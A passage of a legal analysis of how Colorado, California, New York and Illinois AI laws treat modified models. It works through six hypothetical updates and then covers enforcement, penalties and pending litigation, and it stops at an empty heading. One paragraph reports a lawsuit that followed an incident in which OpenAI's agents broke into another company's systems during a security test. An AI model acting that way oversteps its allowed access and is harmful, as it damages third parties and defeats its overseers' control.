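| Mental element | Deliberate change; reasonably foreseeable risk | Deliberate change | Developer knows or should know the likely effect | None | None stated |
| Exemptions | Continued learning that the deployer predetermined | None | Maintenance, cosmetic changes and bug fixes without material effects | Security, aircraft and federal defence systems | None for particular changes; New York exempts some academic research |
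| Who decides first | Whoever makes the change; the deployer for its own assessment | Whoever makes the change | Developer | Developer | Frontier developer |
| Duty triggered | Updated public statement; new impact assessment; developer status | Notice to deployers; developer status if the ADMT becomes covered | Notice to deployers | Training data documentation; developer status | Transparency report |
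| Deadline | 90 days | A reasonable time | A reasonable time | Before public release | Before or at deployment |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's trigger exactly and doesn't define "substantially modified" either. But it alters some of the surrounding definitions, which changes a few of the results below.

### Six updates to one model

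Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and offers it to the public as a chatbot. Under a separate contract, a Colorado lender uses the model to score loan applications. Assume every law is in force, including Colorado's 2024 act, which has since been replaced.

Colorado's 2026 act excludes a general chatbot from its definition of an ADMT if nobody intends, markets or configures it for consequential decisions and a usage policy prohibits that use. Without the lender's contract, the first four updates would probably fall outside the act.

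In the table, "clear" means the statute's words determine the result. "Arguable" means each side has a reasonable textual case, even if one is stronger. "Unanswerable" means the text gives no good basis for choosing.

| Update | 2024 Colorado act | 2026 Colorado act | AB 2013 | SB 53, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Much better cyber skills | No (clear) | No (clear) | Yes (clear) | Probably yes (arguable) |
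| 2. Safety patch | Usually no (arguable) | Notice possible (arguable) | Depends on the effect (arguable) | Probably no (arguable) |
| 3. New tools and internet access | Probably yes (arguable) | Material update (clear) | Yes (clear) | Unanswerable |
| 4. Smaller copy | Depends on who is affected (arguable) | Depends on the loan scores (arguable) | Yes if distilled (clear); otherwise arguable | Probably no (arguable) |
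| 5. Hiring product, for the software company | Yes (clear) | Yes (clear) | Arguable | No (clear, except arguable in Illinois) |
| 6. Hiring product drifts | Depends on the first assessment (arguable) | Not a modification (clear); material update arguable | Arguable | No (clear, except arguable in Illinois) |

### 1. Much better cyber skills

The developer retrains the model, and it becomes far better at breaking into computer networks. Its stated uses and the lender's loan scores stay the same.

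This update doesn't qualify under either Colorado act. The 2024 act required a new risk of "algorithmic discrimination", which doesn't include hacking. Under the 2026 act, the model's use hasn't changed, and a material update has to affect outputs or performance "in a manner relevant to its intended use", which for the lender is scoring loans. Retraining rarely changes only one skill, so the developer would need to test the loan scores before concluding that the update doesn't qualify.

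AB 2013 clearly applies because its definition includes retraining and the model's performance has materially changed. The developer must post training data documentation before the release, but the documentation doesn't have to mention hacking.

SB 53 probably requires a new transparency report, although this is arguable because the act does not define a substantial modification. Certain cyberattacks count as catastrophic risks under the act, and those risks are the main subject of a large developer's report, so a change that affects them would be hard to call insubstantial.

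California's act also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the old report describes the model's cyber risk as low, leaving the report online uncorrected could mislead readers. The developer could reply that the statement was true when it was made, and the act protects reasonable statements made in good faith.

The same arguments apply in New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which could make the new report easier to compare with the old one. From 2028, an outside auditor will probably have to consider whether the update needed a report, because the annual audit covers the whole section that contains the reporting duty. The reporting duty starts a year earlier, so during 2027 Illinois will require reports on substantially modified models but won't require large developers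 to publish how they identify those models.

### 2. A safety patch

The developer fine-tunes the model to refuse more requests that could help someone make a weapon. It now also refuses some harmless chemistry questions.

The patch would usually fall outside the 2024 Colorado test. But the act covers discrimination based on limited proficiency in English, and a badly designed patch might flag awkward phrasing as suspicious. If the model then refused to process some immigrants' loan applications, the patch could have created a new discrimination risk, and the parties would argue about whether that risk was foreseeable.

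The Colorado General Assembly also protected a company's ability to guard against security incidents and malicious activity. The company would have to prove that this exemption applied. Even then, the exemption would let the company release a patch but wouldn't clearly excuse it from the resulting paperwork.

Under the 2026 act, the patch isn't an intentional and substantial modification, and it isn't a material update if the loan scores stay the same. The developer may still have to notify the lender of a change to "risk mitigation", even if the change isn't material. Read literally, this would require a notice about chemistry questions, but the developer could reasonably argue that the requirement covers only risks relevant to lending.

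Under AB 2013, the result depends on how much the patch affects ordinary users. If the chatbot refused 1% of harmless questions before the patch and 2% afterwards, few people would notice. An increase from 1% to 15% would be a material change in functionality, even though the model had become safer. The act sets no numerical threshold, so the cases in between are arguable.

SB 53 probably doesn't require a new transparency report. The old report would overstate the model's danger, which is less serious than understating it. But the act doesn't limit substantial modifications to changes that increase risk, and the report must list general restrictions on use. If the developer also banned chemistry research with the model, the old report's list would be out of date and the case for a new report would be stronger.

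### 3. New tools with unchanged weights

The developer connects the model to a web browser and a program that runs code. It does no further training.

Under AB 2013, this update is a substantial modification because the law applies to a "system or service" and the chatbot can now do new things. But the developer's existing documentation may still be accurate.

The result is also clear under Colorado's 2026 act if the lender's copy can use the browser to look up loan applicants. The browser is "associated software" and is likely to change the scores, so adding it is a material update. The 2024 test probably covered it too, because an online search can reveal an applicant's religion or disability, but the developer could argue that it had blocked such searches or that the resulting discrimination would be lawful.

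SB 53 leaves unclear whether adding tools modifies the *model*. The act defines an artificial intelligence model as an engineered or "machine-based system" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. Both the bare weights and a model connected to a browser fit that definition.

But other provisions treat the model as separate from the software around it. Deploying a model includes making it available for "combination with other software". The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes some harms that a model causes in combination with other software. A browser very probably counts as other software, so on this reading the model is unchanged.

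New York has the same problem, because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copied these provisions. The argument for including tools is a little weaker in Illinois, which defines "artificial intelligence" by referring to another statute and doesn't separately define an AI model.

This is the most worrying of the unclear results because tools can let a model carry out a network attack that it could otherwise only explain.

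### 4. A smaller copy

The result depends on how the developer makes the copy. A developer can quantise the model, with or without further training, by storing each weight less precisely. Using 4 bits instead of 16, for example, shrinks the weights by about three quarters. In distillation, the developer trains a separate, smaller model to imitate the original.

A quantised copy is still a frontier model under SB 53, because it comes from the same 3 × 10^26-operation training run. If it performs almost as well and the developer sells it as a cheaper option, it probably isn't substantially modified. The question is harder if the developer had kept the original on its own servers and now lets anyone download the quantised copy. The release could increase the risk considerably, but mainly because more people control the weights, not because the model has changed.

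A distilled copy is probably outside SB 53 altogether. Suppose the developer uses 10^25 operations to train the smaller model, and the original uses another 3 × 10^25 to write the training examples:

10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 4 × 10^25

Even if both amounts count, the total is below the 10^26 threshold. It would exceed the threshold only if the original model's training also counted, but distillation creates a different model and doesn't modify the original.

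The definition of "deploy" supports this result, because it means making a *frontier model* available. A copy below the threshold isn't a frontier model, so making it available doesn't count as deploying it under the act. The result is arguable, since someone could still call the copy a "version of an existing frontier model", but the developer has the better case.

New York's original rule for distilled copies would probably not have covered simple quantisation. An earlier New York State Senate bill defined knowledge distillation as a "supervised learning technique", and simple quantisation involves no learning.

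Under AB 2013, the distilled copy needs documentation because it is a new system. The quantised copy needs it only if the loss of precision materially changes its performance.

Under Colorado's 2026 act, the smaller copy is a material update if the developer should know that replacing the lender's current version with it is likely to change the loan scores materially. The 2024 test would have covered the copy only if its errors created a new, foreseeable risk of unlawful discrimination, for example because they mostly affected people with names that were rare in the training data.

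### 5. A product for ranking job applicants

A software company with $40 million in revenue and no ownership ties to the developer fine-tunes the model with 2 × 10^22 operations. It sells the result to employers as a tool for ranking job applicants.

| Company | Colorado acts | AB 2013 | SB 53, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Arguable; depends mainly on its marketing, contracts and knowledge | No new duty (clear) | Probably no new report (arguable if it hosts the fine-tuned version) |
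| Software company | Developer under both acts (clear) | Arguable | Not a frontier developer (clear, except arguable in Illinois) |
| Employer | Deployer under both acts (clear) | No duty (clear) | No duty (clear) |

Under the 2026 Colorado act, the model's developer can be responsible for the hiring product without building it. The act's definition of a developer includes a company whose component is designed, marketed, configured or contracted for use in a covered ADMT. The model's developer meets that definition if it advertises the model to makers of hiring software. The relief clause for changed uses wouldn't apply, because hiring was already an advertised use.

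If the contract prohibits use in hiring decisions and the developer doesn't know about the product, the developer has no duties for that product. The case is harder if the developer neither promotes nor prohibits use in hiring and then learns what the software company is doing. The developer can no longer rely on the exclusion for suppliers without "actual knowledge". It probably still falls outside the definition, though, because knowing about a use isn't the same as designing, marketing or contracting for it.

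Under the 2024 act, the model's developer could argue that the heavier duties didn't apply to it because it had made a general model and only the software company had made the high-risk product.

The 2026 act also doesn't clearly require the model's developer to warn the software company when it retrains the original model. A developer must send update notices to deployers, and the software company isn't a deployer if it only sells the product. Because the software company is in the best position to retest the rankings, it should require notice in its contract with the developer.

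Under SB 53, the model's developer probably doesn't have to issue a report for another company's version. But fine-tuning often runs on the developer's own servers. The developer then creates the modified version and makes it available to the software company, which arguably counts as deployment. Read literally, the law could require reports for thousands of customers' versions. The word "substantially" should exclude most of them, since fine-tuning a model to rank job applicants hardly affects catastrophic risk.

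The software company's fine-tuning creates a foreseeable risk of discriminatory hiring, so it met Colorado's 2024 test for a substantial modification. Under the state's 2026 act, the company is a developer simply because it sells a covered ADMT.

How AB 2013 applies is less certain. Goodwin (2025) warned that the act's reference to fine-tuning could extend it to a "vast array of businesses" that use leading models in their products. That is plausible for a chatbot on a public website. A company that sells only to employers can argue that its product isn't for "members of the public". But the definition of that phrase in AGORA's copy of the act expressly excludes affiliates and hospital medical staff, which suggests that other business users may count as the public.

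The company could also argue that a tool showing only a score no longer generates synthetic content. That argument fails if the tool writes a paragraph explaining each ranking.

The software company isn't a frontier developer in California or New York. Both states' laws count only the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the company's 2 × 10^22 operations are one five-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold.

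Illinois left those words out. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "trains, or initiates the training of," a frontier model using enough computing power. Because fine-tuning is a kind of training, and Illinois counts the original training run toward the model's total, a regulator could argue that the software company is training a model well above the threshold. But the better reading is that a company must itself use enough computing power to pass the threshold, since otherwise even a tiny amount of fine-tuning could make a small business a frontier developer.

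The employer has duties because it uses the product, whether or not anyone has modified it. The 2024 act required an impact assessment, and the 2026 act requires the employer to give applicants notices and explanations. If an applicant sues for discrimination, the 2026 act divides fault between the software company and the employer according to their conduct. It also generally voids contract terms that would protect either company from liability for its own share of the fault.

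### 6. The hiring product drifts

The product adjusts its rankings every week based on whom employers hire. After a year, it strongly favours graduates of a few universities, although nobody chose that result.

Under the 2024 Colorado act, this change was exempt if the employer had predetermined it in its first impact assessment and the change met the other conditions for continued learning. Otherwise, the software company could argue that the change wasn't deliberate or that the discrimination risk wasn't new. The employer also had to check each high-risk system for discrimination at least once a year, so it might have discovered the problem anyway.

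The drift isn't an intentional and substantial modification under the 2026 act, because the product still ranks job applicants. It could be a material update, but that is debatable because nobody released a new version. The stronger basis for a notice is the software company's duty to tell employers about changes to the product's limitations, which would apply once the company noticed the preference for certain universities.

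The result under AB 2013 is uncertain because the product may not be publicly available and because gradual learning may not be an "update". The frontier laws don't apply to the software company, for the same reasons they didn't apply when it built the product.

If the original developer's public chatbot learned continuously in the same way, the developer could not tell from SB 53 when its report was due. The act requires the report before or when the developer deploys a modified version, but a model that changes every hour has no obvious release date. The developer could compare the model with the last documented version every month, but the act doesn't require this.

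### Why the results differ

The states differ most on the cyber retraining. One California law clearly applies and another probably does, but neither Colorado act applies. Neither Colorado definition of a modification covers technical changes, however large, that don't affect discrimination or use. This may be reasonable, because the lender would have little use for a notice about hacking.

SB 53 might not cover some changes within its own subject. It may exclude new tools because they aren't part of the model, and distilled copies because they take less computing power to train. AB 2013 covers the widest range of capability changes, but it requires documentation only about training data.

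Other rules cover changes that hardly matter to the recipient. The best example is a Colorado lender, which might get a notice about an AI system refusing chemistry questions. The 2024 test could also apply to a tiny edit, but an edit that disadvantages older applicants matters even if it is small.

California and Illinois both refer to a "substantially modified" model, but the same release could require a report in California and not in Illinois because the two laws define deployment differently. Suppose the original developer gives a modified model to 500 university researchers who are studying how it affects students. Illinois's definition excludes access given mainly for "researching" a model, so no report is due there. California's excludes only development and evaluation. To avoid a report there, the developer would have to argue that the study is a kind of evaluation.

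### Whether one definition could serve both families

A single list of important changes wouldn't work well for all of these laws. A definition that included new uses, discrimination risks, dangerous capabilities and general performance would cover most of these updates, but it would also require a notice to lenders whenever a model got better at hacking, and a catastrophic-risk report when a company adapted a model for hiring. A shorter list would leave out changes that at least one family of laws needs to cover.

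A definition based on technical size would be no better, because the hiring product uses very little computing power but creates serious discrimination risks.

A more promising approach is to extend the accuracy test that would have suited large developers under SB 53 to every document these laws require. A common definition could read: "A change is substantial if the developer knows or reasonably should know that, together with earlier undocumented changes, it makes the latest required document materially inaccurate." It could expressly include changes to weights, tools, instructions and safeguards. The cyber retraining would then require a new transparency report but not a notice to the lender. The browser would require both if it affected the loan scores.

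The states would use the same method but would not always reach the same result, because their documents cover different subjects. This is a strength of the approach, although a company could not assume that one decision about an update would be enough for every state.

The test would work only if the required documents were specific. Company-wide training data pages are too vague, and smaller frontier developers' transparency reports don't have to cover catastrophic risk. Legislatures would need to improve the documents before relying on them to identify important changes.

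The test also can't be used to determine who becomes a developer. The software company in the fifth example has no earlier document to compare with its new product. If the product were compared with the original developer's document, the company could become responsible for a frontier model's safety because its changes made that document slightly inaccurate. Each family of laws would still need its own rule for who is responsible. Colorado's rule would probably depend on selling a product for consequential decisions, and the rule in the frontier laws on computing power or dangerous capabilities.

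SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider how simple the law's definitions of frontier models and developers are to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria are also useful for judging the document test. The test is fairly simple to apply, because a developer would check each update against something it had already written. Outsiders could verify visible changes, such as a new language or tool, but not a hidden improvement in hacking ability.

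## Who enforces these duties and what a dispute would turn on

Almost all cases about unreported updates would come from state attorneys general. As of early December 2026, no known case had depended on whether a modification triggered a duty. The closest disputes are over a company's safeguards and over whether Colorado can enforce its law at all.

### Enforcers and penalties

| Law | Enforcer | Maximum civil penalty | Cure period | Private suits |
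|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Colorado act | Attorney general only | $20,000 per violation | None, but a defence for some violations that a company found and fixed itself | Barred |
| 2026 Colorado act | Attorney general only | $20,000 per violation | 60 days, with exceptions, until 2030 | No new right to sue; existing claims continue |
| California AB 2013 | None named | None of its own | None | Not mentioned |
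| California SB 53 | Attorney general only | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers | None | Only by employees, over retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general only | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None | Barred |

SB 53 sets no penalty for a smaller frontier developer, such as a startup with $300 million in revenue, that fails to publish a required transparency report. A large developer with revenue just above $500 million faces a maximum penalty of about 0.2% of its annual revenue for one missing report.

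California might still be able to act against the startup under its Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general and some local prosecutors sue a business for breaking almost any other law. They can seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The startup could argue that the legislature deliberately spared smaller developers, but SB 53 only restricts who can recover its own penalties, so the state would have a reasonable counterargument.

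The Unfair Competition Law is also the most likely way to enforce AB 2013, which has no enforcement section. A private person can sue under it if the violation caused them to lose money or property, but few people could show that an outdated training data page caused such a loss.

Colorado's penalties come from its Consumer Protection Act. The maximum is $20,000 per violation under both the 2024 act, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, and the 2026 act, according to Arnold & Porter. The guide in Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) also gives $50,000 for repeated violations. That seems to be a mistake, because the Consumer Protection Act sets the $50,000 maximum for violations against people aged 60 or over.

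The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. The Consumer Protection Act counts each consumer or transaction separately. If a vendor fails to tell 200 lenders about a material update and each lender's contract is a separate transaction, the maximum penalty is 200 × $20,000 = $4 million. The vendor would argue that it made one decision and committed one violation.

Colorado will probably bring few cases at first. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026 act in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. That money also has to support the rulemaking. With so little added staff, the department will depend heavily on complaints from deployers and consumers.

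### Colorado's 60-day cure period

Before suing under the 2026 act, the attorney general must send a notice of violation if they consider a cure possible. The company has 60 days from receiving the notice to fix the problem. The governor's working group had proposed 90 days, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2026).

The act doesn't define a cure. A vendor that failed to report an update can send the notice late, but by then its customers may have given rejected applicants the wrong explanation. The attorney general could decide that the violation can't be cured, or could accept a late notice only if the vendor also helped its customers correct those explanations.

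The attorney general doesn't have to offer a cure period to a company that violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. Arnold & Porter tell companies that the cure provision "will not apply" if they knowingly violate the law or ignore potential violations. But the act still lets the attorney general offer a cure period for knowing or repeated violations, and it makes no exception for ignoring potential ones.

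The word "knowingly" will matter for update notices, because an update can be material if the developer *should* have known its likely effect. Suppose a vendor never tests a retrained loan-scoring tool and so doesn't discover that many scores have changed. It has probably broken the act, but not knowingly, so it would normally get 60 days to fix the violation. A vendor that ran the test, saw the change and stayed silent could lose that cure period. Treating the vendor that hid the result more harshly is reasonable, but some vendors may conclude that it's safer not to test.

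It is also unclear whether "knowingly" means knowing the facts or knowing that the law required a notice. A vendor may know that 2% of applicants received different results but honestly believe that 2% isn't material. That vendor can lose the cure period if knowing the facts is enough, but otherwise keeps it.

Crenshaw asked the department to specify that "knowing" and "repeated" violations mean systemic or uncorrected noncompliance, not isolated errors. That is a sensible reading of "repeated", which could otherwise cover a vendor that failed to send one email to 200 lenders. It is a poor reading of "knowing", because a vendor can deliberately hide a single update.

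When the attorney general discovers another violation during a lawsuit, the court may reduce the penalty if the company fixes that violation within 60 days of written notice.

The cure subsection expires on 1 January 2030, and the act doesn't specify what happens to cure periods already running. A vendor that receives a notice on 20 November 2029 would normally have until 19 January 2030, 18 days after the subsection expires. The subsection also requires the attorney general to report annually on lawsuits and cure periods. The reports start in January 2028, so the legislature can expect only two before the requirement ends.

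### The attorney general's stated priorities

In a cover letter to the October draft rules, quoted by Crenshaw, the department wrote that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies came into compliance. An intentional violation is normally a knowing one, so most of the cases the department plans to bring first don't require a cure period. Under this policy, the department's restraint would protect a company that made an honest mistake more than the 60-day cure period would.

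The enforcement policy isn't binding, as Crenshaw points out, and the letter neither defines "egregious" nor gives examples. Attorney General Phil Weiser's final term ends in January 2027, days after the act takes effect, and his successor could choose other priorities. Crenshaw asked the department to delay the rules' obligations for at least twelve months, provide a grace period or phase them in, or else write the enforcement policy into Rule 1. Including the policy in the rule would give companies something to rely on, but "egregious" would still need a definition.

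### How a private lawsuit could raise the question

Only the attorney general can enforce the 2026 act's notice duties, so a lender can't sue a vendor under the act for failing to report an update. The lender may still be able to sue for breach of contract.

A court could still have to decide whether a developer missed a required notice in a dispute over who pays for a discrimination claim. The act generally voids contract terms that make one company pay for another's discrimination. It makes an exception for a developer whose customer used the tool in a way the developer didn't intend or contract for, but only if the developer complied with section 6-1-1702, which includes the duty to send update notices.

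Suppose a lender uses a loan-scoring tool to screen job applicants, and a rejected applicant sues both the lender and the vendor. The vendor asks the lender to cover its costs under their contract. The lender replies that the vendor never reported last year's retraining, so the vendor didn't comply with section 6-1-1702 and can't rely on the exception. The vendor could answer that the missed notice concerned loans, not hiring. The act doesn't specify whether the developer must have complied in every respect or only for the disputed use.

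A private discrimination suit might produce the first ruling on a "material update", because such suits don't depend on the attorney general's budget or priorities.

### Proving that an unreported update was substantial

Colorado's 2026 act is the clearest about what a state must prove. The attorney general must show that the vendor released an update to a covered tool, that the update was likely to have a material effect, that the vendor knew or should have known this, and that it didn't notify deployers within a reasonable time.

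The best evidence would come from running the same 10,000 past loan applications through versions 3 and 4 of the tool. If 600 applicants crossed the lender's cut-off in either direction, the update clearly affected the outputs. But the definition depends on what was *likely* when the vendor released version 4, so the attorney general would also need the vendor's test results, or an expert who could explain that ordinary testing would have revealed the change.

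The comparison may be impossible if the vendor has deleted version 3. The act requires developers to keep version identifiers and changelogs for three years but doesn't clearly require them to keep the old software. The lender's stored scores might then be the only evidence of how version 3 behaved, and they would cover different applicants from those version 4 scored.

According to Chambers and Partners, the 2026 act also dropped the attorney general's specific power to demand a developer's documentation within 90 days. The attorney general can still use the Consumer Protection Act's general powers to investigate and issue subpoenas. A missing changelog would itself be a violation, so a vendor couldn't avoid all liability by keeping poor records.

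A case under the 2024 act would have been harder, because the state would have had to prove that the update created a *new* discrimination risk, and therefore what risks the old version carried. Under AB 2013, the state wouldn't need to prove knowledge, and public test scores might be enough to show that a chatbot's performance had materially changed. Proving a violation would be more difficult, because a vague training data page may still be accurate after the update.

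An SB 53 case against a large frontier developer would need several kinds of evidence:

| What California must prove | Likely evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training passed 10^26 operations | Computing logs and bills | Outsiders can only estimate the total |
| The company is a large frontier developer | Accounts of the company and its affiliates | Usually none |
| It deployed a changed version | Release logs, customers' records and changes in the model's answers | The company may have kept the old name |
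| The change was substantial | Tests of both versions, staff messages and the company's framework | The act doesn't define the term |
| It published no report in time | Dated copies of its website | It may argue that an older report covered the new version |

SB 53 imposes no general duty to keep changelogs or old versions. An employee could be the best source of evidence, because the act protects certain safety staff who report a violation to the attorney general. Knowing only that an update happened would not be enough. A message in which a manager decided against a new report despite a large jump in hacking scores would be much more useful.

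### What a published test is worth in court

California could claim that a large developer failed to publish a report for a substantially modified model and, separately, that it failed to follow its own framework. Failing to follow the framework is a violation even if the change wasn't substantial under the act. If a court accepted both claims, the maximum penalty for one release would be $2 million, though the company would argue that California was punishing it twice for the same omission.

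The second claim is easier to prove when the framework has a measurable test. Suppose a company promises a new report whenever a model crosses one of its risk thresholds, and its own results show that an update crossed one. California wouldn't need to persuade the court what "substantially modified" means. The crossing would also support the first claim, because the company had treated it as important enough to report.

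Google's test would be harder to use because it depends partly on what Google believes about its case for accepting a model's risks. California would need internal documents showing that Google held that belief, or evidence that nobody could honestly have believed otherwise. OpenAI's "light touch" evaluations are optional, so there may be no promise to break, and the state would have to rely on the first claim.

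A company that followed its own test would have a good defence to the framework claim but only a partial defence to the other claim. It could show that it had a test, applied it before the release and recorded the result. California could reply that the test ignored an obvious danger, such as fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. California's case would be strongest if the company's own safety staff had criticised the test before the release.

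### A vagueness defence

A company could also argue that the law is too vague to enforce. The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process requires laws to give fair notice of what they require and to set standards clear enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. SB 53 is clearly open to this argument because it doesn't define "substantially modified" or set a numerical threshold, and no California agency can issue a rule explaining the phrase.

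The US Supreme Court's decision in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) would help the state. The court applied a less strict test to business regulation, partly because companies can study the rules in advance and may be able to ask for clarification. It also tolerated more uncertainty in civil penalties than in criminal ones. And a company whose conduct a law clearly covers can't challenge the law by citing other cases where its coverage is less clear, so a developer that made its model far better at hacking would struggle to use the uncertainty about new languages as a defence.

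The company would answer that the same decision requires a stricter test when a law threatens free speech, and that mandatory reports are compelled speech. The state would reply that the reports are commercial disclosures, an argument similar to one a federal judge provisionally accepted in xAI's suit against AB 2013.

A large frontier developer can also hardly claim it didn't know what the phrase meant after publishing its own interpretation in its framework. Its best reply is that the state is now using a different interpretation. Smaller developers have a stronger vagueness argument because they have no framework, but SB 53 doesn't penalise them.

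The argument is weaker in New York, where the new oversight office could define the phrase, and a developer could ask it to.

The objection that companies lack fair warning is weaker still against Colorado's 2026 act. Which effects count as "material" is uncertain at the margins, but the developer has to know or have reason to know of the effect, and the cure period normally gives the company an explicit warning before any penalty. The state can no longer rely on the cure period once it ends in 2030. Until then, companies that broke the law knowingly may get no warning, but they are the least able to complain of unfair surprise.

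### The allegations against OpenAI

The most prominent allegation under SB 53 is about safeguards rather than a missing report. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, The Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk without applying safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said the framework required those safeguards only in narrower circumstances.

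The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how a case about a company's own test might develop. The Midas Project relied on the framework's wording, OpenAI interpreted it differently, and outsiders had no easy way to settle the matter. The dispute didn't depend on whether the model was a substantially modified version of an earlier one, because OpenAI published a system card with the release.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The suit followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security test. A court could decide whether the safeguards were adequate without deciding whether OpenAI had substantially modified a model.

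### xAI v. Weiser

The most important pending case about Colorado's law is xAI's challenge to the 2024 act, filed on 9 April 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI made six claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause. It mainly argued that the ban on algorithmic discrimination would make developers change their models' answers to match Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that the act allowed discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

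*XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (Mealey's) quotes three terms that xAI called inadequately defined, "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination". Although the definition of a modification isn't among them, the 2024 version depended on new risks of algorithmic discrimination, so a ruling that "algorithmic discrimination" was too vague would have undermined the modification trigger as well.

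The United States joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Squire Patton Boggs describes this as the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order. The government argued that the act pushed companies to adjust their systems based on race and other characteristics to remove disparities. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) reports that the government also challenged the disclosure duties as compelled speech.

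On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a joint request to pause the case. He didn't rule on any of the constitutional claims. The order prohibits the attorney general from starting an investigation or enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a future motion by xAI for a preliminary injunction. It covers the 2024 act and any replacement enacted in the same legislative session, and its protection isn't limited to xAI.

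Law firms and reporters have described the order's effect differently. McDermott's account suggests that the attorney general must simply wait until 14 days after the ruling to enforce the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes violations before that date as protected from penalties and investigation. The order's wording supports Bloomberg Government's description, because it protects violations based on when they occur. A company that failed to send an update notice during this period could therefore be safe from enforcement even afterwards, unless the court changed the order.

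The deadline for xAI's injunction motion is also disputed. The order gives the company 28 days after "final adoption of rulemaking" that implements the 2024 act or its replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine counted 28 days from the new legislation, which gave a deadline of 11 June 2026. Chambers and Partners, McDermott and Squire Patton Boggs all count from the final rules. That is the better reading, and it fits the docket, which as of 16 November showed no injunction motion and no activity since April except a lawyer's withdrawal in October.

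If the attorney general adopted final rules on 15 December 2026, xAI's motion would be due by 12 January 2027. If the court then ruled on 1 April, the protected period would end on 15 April. The 2026 act would have been in force since 1 January, but the attorney general couldn't pursue violations from its first three and a half months.

If the attorney general adopts the rules late, the protection lasts longer, because xAI's 28 days don't start until then. Business groups that asked for more time to prepare may therefore already have it, although they can't know how much. The order also doesn't cover what happens if xAI never files its motion. The attorney general would presumably have to ask the court to lift the restriction.

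xAI will probably need to rewrite much of its complaint. The 2026 act removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was the main target of the case. The company could still attack the required disclosures as compelled speech. It could also argue that the new rules on liability for discrimination put the same pressure on developers less directly.

### Whether the 2024 act applied from 30 June 2026

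Commentators usually describe the 2026 act as replacing the 2024 act before the older law took effect. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) treated the older rules as already repealed in July. Chambers and Partners called the new law a six-month reprieve, and Zweifel-Keegan called the old one "never implemented".

The text doesn't quite support this. Section 5 of the 2026 act postpones nearly everything, including the repeal of the old provisions, until 1 January 2027. Only a few other provisions took effect when the governor signed the act in May. The 2024 act's duties were due to begin on 30 June 2026, and the new act didn't change that date, so formally they probably applied for the last six months of 2026.

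A court would need a strong reason to add a delay that the legislature left out, because the legislature had postponed the same duties in 2025 by changing their start date and could have done so again. The best contrary argument is that the legislature clearly didn't want companies to build an expensive compliance program for six months and then abandon it.

There doesn't seem to be an official answer. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists 1 January 2027 as the new law's start date and doesn't mention the June date.

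If the old duties applied, a vendor that created a new discrimination risk by retraining a hiring tool on 15 July 2026 had to update its public statement by 13 October. A vendor that did the same on 15 October had until 13 January 2027, but the duty would end before then.

Colorado law generally preserves penalties that a company incurred before a repeal, so the repeal alone wouldn't excuse the first vendor, but the April court order probably does. Nobody else can sue under the 2024 act. The question could still matter in a contract dispute. If the vendor promised its customers that it would comply with all applicable laws, a customer might argue that the missed update broke that promise.

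### Which rulemaking power was in force

Another oddity in section 5 is that it probably cites the wrong subsection. The provisions it lists as taking effect in May 2026 include section 6-1-1706(6), which preserves parties' ability to bring other companies into a lawsuit. There was little reason to start that provision early. The attorney general's general rulemaking power would have been useful immediately, but it is in section 6-1-1706(5), which doesn't take effect until January.

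The mistake could affect rules that the attorney general adopts before the end of 2026. The powers to make rules on explanations for rejected consumers and on consumers' rights did take effect in May, but the draft rules also cover other subjects, including what developers must disclose.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) comes closest to an official answer. Its statement of legal authority cites section 6-1-1706(5) without mentioning that section's later start date. It also cites the 2024 act's rulemaking power, section 6-1-1707 "as enacted by SB24-205", which would still exist in late 2026 because the repeal wouldn't yet have taken effect. The department therefore treats at least this part of the 2024 act as still in force, though that doesn't prove it thinks companies' duties began in June.

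A challenger could argue that the 2024 power covered only rules for the 2024 act. The rules most closely related to modifications are the most exposed to this argument. In the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), Rule 4 on midstream developers and Rule 5 on developers' documentation cite only the disputed powers as their specific authority. Rule 6, on explanations to consumers, also cites a power that took effect in May.

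The challenge would probably fail. Rule 1 also cites the attorney general's general rulemaking power under the Consumer Protection Act, which doesn't depend on either AI law. The rules wouldn't take effect until 1 January 2027, the same day as section 6-1-1706(5). If the department were worried, it could adopt Rules 4 and 5 again after that date. Any later rule defining a material update wouldn't have this problem.

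### Federal pressure in December 2026

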